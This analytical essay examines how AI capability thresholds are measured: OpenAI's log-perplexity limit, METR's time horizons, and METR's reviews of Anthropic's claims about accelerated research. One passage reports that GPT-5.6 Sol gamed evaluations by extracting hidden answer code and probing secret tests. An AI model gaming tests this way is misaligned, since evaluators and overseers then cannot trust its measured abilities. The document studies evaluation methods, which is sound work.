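OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this test text as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Keeping the text private helps to prevent other companies from training on it, but outsiders need both the text and the model to repeat the measurement, and at present almost none have both. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the text a special case. Competent evaluators with the text and the model would get the same score, but the choice of text might favour OpenAI. A model that has seen a lot of other code by the same engineers will probably predict their habits better than an equally capable model that hasn't.

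Scores also depend on the tokenizer, because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole file, so that the values of −ln p add up to 200 for each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 200/250 = 0.80. If the other's cuts it into 200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 200/200 = 1.00. The second model gets a worse score although it predicted the file equally well. Suleyman suggested that companies report bits per byte instead, which converts the total to bits and divides it by the file's size in bytes. If the file has 1,000 bytes, both models score 200/(1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29.

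This may affect even OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its graph does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer pieces, the graph would understate the later models' progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because he says OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small.

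These problems are mostly technical, and developers could reduce them by agreeing on a larger set of texts and reporting bits per byte. Mowshowitz also thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because a series of scores for one company's models is already informative. But a limit that applied to every company would need comparable scores.

The abilities that models gain after pretraining are much harder to deal with. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal, and notes that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. On OpenAI's own graph, as Mowshowitz reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, which suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. During those years OpenAI also began treating its models as High in biology, starting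 with ChatGPT agent, and added safeguards. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might not have detected the change that led to those safeguards.

Pachocki could reply that GPT-4's base model already had much of this potential, and that OpenAI took years to bring it out. This may be true, but it makes log-perplexity a weaker safety limit. If an ordinary chatbot and a system that needs special protection can have the same score, the people setting the limit have to allow a margin for elicitation, as they do with other tests.

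Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point in response to the graph. Mowshowitz adds that lower log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. The jump gives some reason to expect surprises at lower scores, but a single jump cannot show where the next one will come. OpenAI could test the link between scores and capabilities by predicting, before training a model, what it will be able to do at a given score.

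No model can predict text perfectly, because some choices in it are effectively random, and nobody knows the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code. If this minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller gains in log-perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence near the minimum, so the spacing of successive limits would depend on the minimum, which developers can only estimate.

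A low perplexity score is also weak evidence that a model's answers are correct, a point Google DeepMind researchers have made, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that predicts text well will also predict the mistakes people make.

Staff at METR were fairly positive about the proposal. Ajeya Cotra called log-perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for slowing development. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure it was the right measure but thought it much better than limiting only computing power. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, so a company could stay under a fixed limit on computing power while its models improved quickly. Better prediction, however, would lower their log-perplexity.

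### A limit relative to people

In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it is well aligned. It said the limits could rise as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow". OpenAI favoured setting them using log-perplexity, which it called "our closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations.

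The proposed measure does not fit this purpose well. An IQ score is a comparison with people, because test designers define 100 as the average of a human sample. Log-perplexity includes no such comparison. A model that scores 0.70 predicts OpenAI's code better than one that scores 0.76, but the scores don't show whether either model is slightly or vastly more capable than people. If people became more capable, as OpenAI hopes, the score would not indicate how far the limit should move.

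An earlier experiment suggests that asking people to predict the same text would not help evaluators. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people and models on two tests. The first measured how often people correctly guessed the next token. The second asked people which of two tokens was more likely and used their answers to estimate a human perplexity. People did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 on both tests.

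On this measure, models already outperformed people in 2022, but the small GPT-3 model could do hardly any of the work people are paid for. A rule against exceeding the human score would have banned models that nobody considers dangerous. OpenAI's engineers would probably do better than most people on their own code, but their score would not be a useful measure of human intelligence.

OpenAI could instead choose a number based on what models can do. If tests showed that models at 0.70 could replace its best researchers, the company might set the limit there. Those tests would still have to compare models with people, with all the usual difficulties, and the score would only record the result. The number would also become outdated once better post-training let a model at 0.75 do the same work. A time horizon is at least measured in hours of human work, although it has its own problems.

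### Easy measurement and relevance to harm

Log-perplexity is easy to measure partly because it leaves out most of what makes a model dangerous, including whether it has tools, who is using it, and what goal it is pursuing. A laboratory trial with novices comes much closer to measuring the harm, but it is slow and expensive, and experts can disagree about what the result means. How easy or hard a measure is to obtain does not determine whether it is relevant.

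MASK was easy to score, but AI Lab Watch argued that it has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger it was supposed to limit. This seems broadly right, because a model that lies when a user's instructions push it to may have no aims of its own, while a model secretly working against its developer might answer all 1,000 questions honestly. Log-perplexity is more relevant, because models that predict better have generally been more capable. But the connection is loose, as the similar scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show.

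How closely a measure must be connected to the danger depends on what the company will do when a model reaches the number. Magic planned only to run more tests, so a rough measure was good enough for its trigger. A limit that stops development needs a much closer connection.

A binding limit could also weaken the connection between log-perplexity and other abilities. Until now, developers have wanted to lower log-perplexity, and other abilities have improved as it fell. A company that has promised not to go below 0.70 would have a reason to put more effort into reasoning, tools and other techniques that make a model more capable at the same score. It could keep its promise while building the kind of system the limit was intended to delay. Developers would have to keep checking the number against tests of what models can do, and a model with a lower score would not necessarily be more dangerous.

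OpenAI seems to accept part of this, since it wants to use log-perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and concedes that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". It has not explained what should happen when the measures disagree. If a model's log-perplexity stayed above 0.70 but other tests suggested it could automate most of the company's research, someone would have to decide whether the limit applied.

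## Whether "human-level" names a measurable quantity

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, which seems to supply the number that a phrase such as "mid-career research engineer" lacks. That number depends on whose hours evaluators choose to count and how often they require the model to succeed. They could time average engineers or the best available, and newcomers to a project or the people who wrote its code.

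Supporters of human comparisons think evaluators can settle these choices and then measure the result. Critics think the result depends so heavily on the choices that evaluators learn little about the model from it. METR has gone furthest in trying to measure it, and its data partly support both sides. The data clearly show that models are improving, but the same model's horizon can be two minutes or a working week, depending on choices that thresholds usually don't specify.

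### Which people, and under what conditions

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon and also reported a small experiment relevant to who should count as the human. The researchers took real problems from METR's own code and timed both its maintainers and outside contractors, who were experienced professionals but had never worked on it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the four problems that both groups tried, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and some of their solutions were worse.

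The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. A company could truthfully say that its model matched skilled programmers on tasks of a certain length, even if its own staff would finish the same tasks in a tenth of the time. The models also had different weaknesses from the contractors, who often did not know the tools that the code relied on. The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real project.

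Even within one group, the number depends on how its members' times are summarized. Suppose five engineers solve a problem in 20, 30, 45, 80 and 200 minutes. The best time is 20 minutes, the median is 45 and the ordinary average is 75. METR uses the geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the five times, or about 53 minutes, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. This is sensible, but a threshold about replacing leading specialists would need something closer to the best time.

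Human baselines also depend on which tools people can use. METR barred its contractors from using AI on most of the longer tasks but allowed it on a set of eight-hour research problems, so the human scores on those problems may be higher than people could achieve without AI. As AI tools improve, a baseline that allows them will keep rising. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement avoids this by comparing researchers with what they could do in 2024, but evaluators then have to reconstruct how people worked that year, which gets harder over time.

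Readers can allow for such choices only if developers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks a developer to state how many people took part in its human baseline, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. It also asks what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human baseline, the standard asks the developer to explain why and offer another point of reference.

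*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developer reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The standard covers much more than human baselines, so this is only indirect evidence about them. Still, "above the human baseline" means little if readers don't know whether the humans were specialists and how carefully they worked.

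### How METR measures a time horizon

Software tasks have one clear advantage over questions about a model's own situation, which is that a person and a model can attempt the same task. METR's method uses this as follows:

1. METR pays people to attempt each task and times them. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes does not affect the result.
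3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, most often 50%.

The people timed were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The tasks ranged from picking out a certain kind of file, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours, though a few took longer.

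The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve. If P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, then

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, because when t = h the fraction t/h is 1 and P is 1/2. The second, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

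p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, for example, 1/p − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for that long. The model usually finishes these tasks much faster than people do. Its success rate also varies widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

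Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. When a model repeated a task, its attempts all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, with success rates given by METR's type of curve, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length therefore succeeds consistently on some of them and fails consistently on others, and the horizon does not show which.

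Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to their human contractors. They had paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, so they expected a human horizon of about eight hours, but they measured about an hour and a half. By that figure, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already passed the human level in 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they might earn more. They are probably right, but then the human level on METR's scale depends partly on how METR paid people.

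The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* extends the comparison to the task length at which a model's success rate drops below people's, since people also fail more often at longer tasks. This length is extremely sensitive to the slopes of the two success curves. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a β of 0.55, while a model has a horizon of 289 minutes. If the model's β is 0.65, it does better than people on tasks of up to about 2,900 hours. If its β is 0.60, the limit rises to about 1.8 million hours. These slopes are invented, but real estimates of β are uncertain enough to change the result as drastically, so it would be a mistake to read such a figure as a measure of superhuman ability.

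### How often is often enough

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 show how much depends on the success rate. Its horizon was 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values determine the curve, because

27/289 = (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

A working week is 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. At that length, the model's chance of success would be

P = 1 / (1 + (2,400/289)^0.585) ≈ 0.22

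The length at which it would succeed 95% of the time is 289 × (1/0.95 − 1)^(1/0.585), or just under two minutes.

| Success rate required | Task length, in human time |
|---|---|
| 22% | 40 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 98% | 22 seconds |

Only the 50% and 80% rows are METR's estimates. The others are calculated by extrapolating further than the data can support, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. But they show that whether a model "can do a person's week of work" depends on the success rate required. Anthropic's old checkpoint, software tasks of two to eight hours, has the same problem. On this curve, the model would succeed at 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks, and two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

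The extrapolated values also depend on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests an alternative in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the chance of success on a 40-hour task would be 0.5^(2,400/289), or 0.3% instead of 22%, and the 95% horizon would be 21 minutes instead of two. The half-life curve also gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, a poor fit to METR's published 27. But this is weak evidence about which shape is right, because METR derived its 80% figure from the same logistic curve instead of estimating it separately.

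METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 are an example of this problem. The model occasionally failed very short tasks. In a post on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The failures on short tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The model would have reached a threshold of ten hours at 50% only because it sometimes failed short tasks.

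METR prefers 50% for practical reasons. Measuring a horizon accurately takes many tasks that the model completes at about the chosen rate, and very high rates require far more tasks. In a January post for METR (2026) on the method's limitations, a main author on the original paper estimated that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. The calculation is similar to the one for ruling out a 1% success rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the method would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

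The choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, which is a good defence of METR's chart as a record of progress. But it doesn't help with a threshold, which has to place a single model above or below a line, because the choice of rate greatly changes each model's horizon. The 80% horizons in that study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was more than tenfold.

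Critics of the 50% figure say that succeeding only half the time is of little use, and the January post accepts that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. No single rate suits every threshold, because reliability matters a lot when mistakes are serious and hard to spot, but much less in cyberattacks, which an attacker can repeat until one succeeds.

### Readings at the end of the scale

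By 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, and their horizons had become hard to measure. The essay *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks would take a person one to four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 fell. With so few tasks, a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the model was simply very good at a few of them.

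| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

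METR reported only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The following month, METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In another, it hid programs in its draft submissions to learn what the secret tests contained.

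METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the job, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can. But a model might cheat on a task it could also have done honestly, and then counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids both overstating and understating the model's ability, but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. This is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

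METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Their spread would have made it hard to apply the proposal to halt development at a horizon of two months, which is 334 hours at METR's rate of 167 working hours a month. GPT-5.6 Sol was far below that limit if cheating counted as failure, and possibly above it if cheating counted as success. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but based that conclusion on other test scores and the long-term trend.

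METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 could arguably finish week-long tasks a year earlier, if a success rate of 22% is enough.

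The new suite includes much longer tasks, whose lengths METR has had to estimate. Few people will spend weeks on a test problem under timed conditions, so longer horizons are likely to depend increasingly on such estimates. METR thought that 80% of its estimates in the previous suite were within a factor of four of the true length. With that margin of error, a task estimated at 40 hours could actually take 10 hours, or 160. METR also thinks its estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest.

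### Whether an hour is always the same size

Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic doubt about hours as a unit. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

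They also calculated an ability score for each model, which does not have to be in hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. So METR's chart seems to show the models' relative capabilities well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat off. This helps explain how the trend can be sound while individual horizons are doubtful. It also weakens the chart as support for a human-level threshold, because such a threshold depends on the labels being right.

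Difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattened again, a modest improvement could take a model from a one-week horizon to a three-month horizon, and a company with a two-month threshold would get little warning. If difficulty rose more steeply, progress would appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian's method could detect either pattern, but only with enough long test tasks.

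The unit also changes with the kind of work. METR's January post reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. OpenAI found no connection between price and a model's success rate on a set of paid freelance programming jobs, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer. METR's author says he still does not know why.

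These differences are a serious problem for any threshold that refers to a whole person, because a model's horizon in its best field is a poor predictor of its horizon in its worst, and a job may require both fields. Thresholds for a single activity, such as finding software flaws, avoid most of this problem.

### Work that no program can mark

METR's original tasks came with clear instructions and a program to mark the results. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks a "messiness" score, with one point for each of 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

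Each additional point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length alone would predict. Success improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that models have not plateaued on messy ones. But a research paper is messier than anything in the suite, so the data cannot show how well models would do on one. The researchers also chose features they expected would be hard for the models of the time, and later models may struggle with different ones.

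The November update tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks cover only a small part of what judgement involves, but they show that evaluators can compare models with people on work that no program can mark, provided they accept human opinion as the measure. The result then depends on the judges as well as the people in the baseline.

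The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's figures greatly overstate what models can do in real research. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. At OpenAI, the task length at which agents succeed half the time would then be about two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

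Much of this gap could come from the choice of people. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the estimates resemble the maintainers' times in METR's small experiment. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so three hours of a researcher's work might take an outsider 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes a working week. This is at most a partial explanation, because the ratio comes from only four problems in one codebase and OpenAI's tasks were surely messier. Still, METR and OpenAI could report very different horizons without either being wrong.

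Naam's other point is harder to explain this way. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A constant difference between insiders and outsiders would make every horizon shorter without slowing the growth. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have started giving agents harder work as they improved. But if the slower growth continues, it would be good evidence that progress on tasks with an answer key only partly carries over to research.

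METR compares its tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do, and it warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs. The time horizon is therefore closer to Anthropic's abandoned threshold, which described an entry-level remote researcher, than to OpenAI's, which describes a mid-career engineer who presumably knows the company's code. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean doubled research output, because people still have to give instructions and check the results. METR had to use Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

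At long horizons, even the meaning of the comparison becomes unclear. People who spend three years on a project talk to colleagues and get regular feedback from a manager. METR's author asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do such a project with the same feedback or with none. He says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved interacting with a person. Anthropic's threshold of replacing its entire research staff is at least clearer on this point, since the staff includes many of the people who would otherwise give the feedback.

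## How evaluators disagreed over thresholds for automated AI research

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's thresholds for automated research more closely than any others. METR reviewed the company's case in May 2026 and again that autumn, when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to non-public data. If competent evaluators with the same evidence can ever agree on whether such a threshold has been crossed, they should have agreed here. METR and Anthropic mostly agreed on the numbers, but not on how to describe them or on when those numbers put the company over its threshold.

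### From tests to a staff survey

As long as models failed its research tests, Anthropic could argue fairly easily that they were not ready to replace a researcher, but that argument stopped working once they began to pass. *wunan's shortform*, a post on LessWrong, describes an Anthropic system card in which all the company's tests of AI research were close to saturation. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Three tasks are too few to show much, since a model with a 30% chance of completing each one would complete at least two about a fifth of the time. By August, Benzinga (2026) reported, Anthropic was less confident in its own assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

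Anthropic also asked its staff for their opinions. Researchers who use a model all day know the unwritten parts of their job, which no test covers, so their view on whether the model could do that job is useful. The card that wunan describes includes heavy users' estimates of how much the model had increased their output. The median estimate was twofold and the mean was more than threefold, which suggests that a few people gave very high figures. wunan suspected that the estimates were inflated.

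Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of this kind. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published on 8 May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### METR's objections to the survey

METR thought the survey results gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk", partly because the sample was too small. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. The formula used for 20 failed test runs implies that up to 14% of similar employees might still say yes. This assumes the company picked the 20 at random, which it would not have done if it wanted heavy users' opinions.

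METR also wanted more finely graded answers. If the only options are yes and no, and each of the 20 staff thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could do the job, they will all answer no. The company would then have no record of that 30% estimate. METR also criticised the survey's framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

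Another complaint was that Anthropic's summary counted one respondent's blank answer as a no. This matters more in a small survey than in a large one, because a single yes could be a warning. No one should assume how that respondent would have answered.

METR's last major objection was to the argument rather than the survey. METR said Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the work. A hundred assistants that each need supervision might speed up a laboratory a lot even if none of them could replace a researcher.

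METR had seen private material when it made these criticisms. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this material, including the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants, and some results from internal monitoring for faster research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

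METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of them. METR's reasons are better than Anthropic's, but part of its evidence existed only because the model had been in use for three months. A company that has to decide on safeguards before release can't wait for that kind of evidence.

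### How well people judge their own productivity

METR had good reason to distrust the staff's impressions. In 2025 it ran a trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

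AI increased the time the developers needed by 19%. They had predicted before starting that it would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The models in the trial are long out of date, so its results don't show how much current models help a programmer. The trial is still a good reason not to accept self-reported productivity without checking it, because the developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work.

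*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes the difficulties METR had when it tried to update the trial in 2026. Developers had come to depend on AI so much that they would not do the AI-free tasks that the trial needed for comparison. The way they worked had also changed, which made time per task a less useful measure. METR believed that AI was now improving productivity but said it could no longer measure the effect reliably with this design. The 2025 trial suggests that surveys exaggerate the benefit of AI, but an updated trial would probably understate it, because the developers who gain most may be the ones who refuse to work without AI.

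Records of work don't rely on people's impressions, but they can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

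Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led its original work on time horizons, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code had raised researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good as the old and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that a researcher's output had more than doubled. As a rough illustration, suppose that output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so that it grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code would then give √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the weakest, since code that takes almost no effort to write will often be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

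Even a figure that everyone accepted could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic had said it took seriously a claim that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay considered an effect that large very unlikely. An employee who says "four times" may mean only that she finishes her programming four times as fast, which could be true even if the company fell far short of the stricter standard.

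### What counts as a doubling

The acceleration ground in Anthropic's current threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the pace it would make without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) mentions a further condition, that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. The threshold does not depend on anyone's productivity.

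Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but that it added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

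METR had access to the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR was right, because no method available to either organisation can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public report would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

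Neither METR nor Anthropic disputed the figure, and they differed little on the verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. METR objected to a sentence that was probably true but gave little idea of how uncertain Anthropic was.

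Anthropic's next estimate was also hard to compare with the threshold. Mowshowitz recalls that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. This is a lower bound, so the true figure could be above 2.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked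 that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR reported that its team still disagreed, although most members supported the central conclusion.

The main evidence that METR could publish came from AECI, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the most recent models were unreleased internal ones, which METR did not test itself. It used Anthropic's scores for them and, as Brinsa explains, dated each by when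 it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz notes that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it only accounts for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An evaluator could therefore place Anthropic below the threshold or well above it without making a mistake in the analysis.

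Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports another reading, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to produce a single jump in ability. Allowing for a jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Figures Anthropic published earlier in the year give a rough check on this. Its index had risen by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. At 1.9 times the old rate, the index would gain about 26 points in a year. If 5.8 of those points came from a one-time jump, the remaining 20 would be about 1.5 times the old rate.

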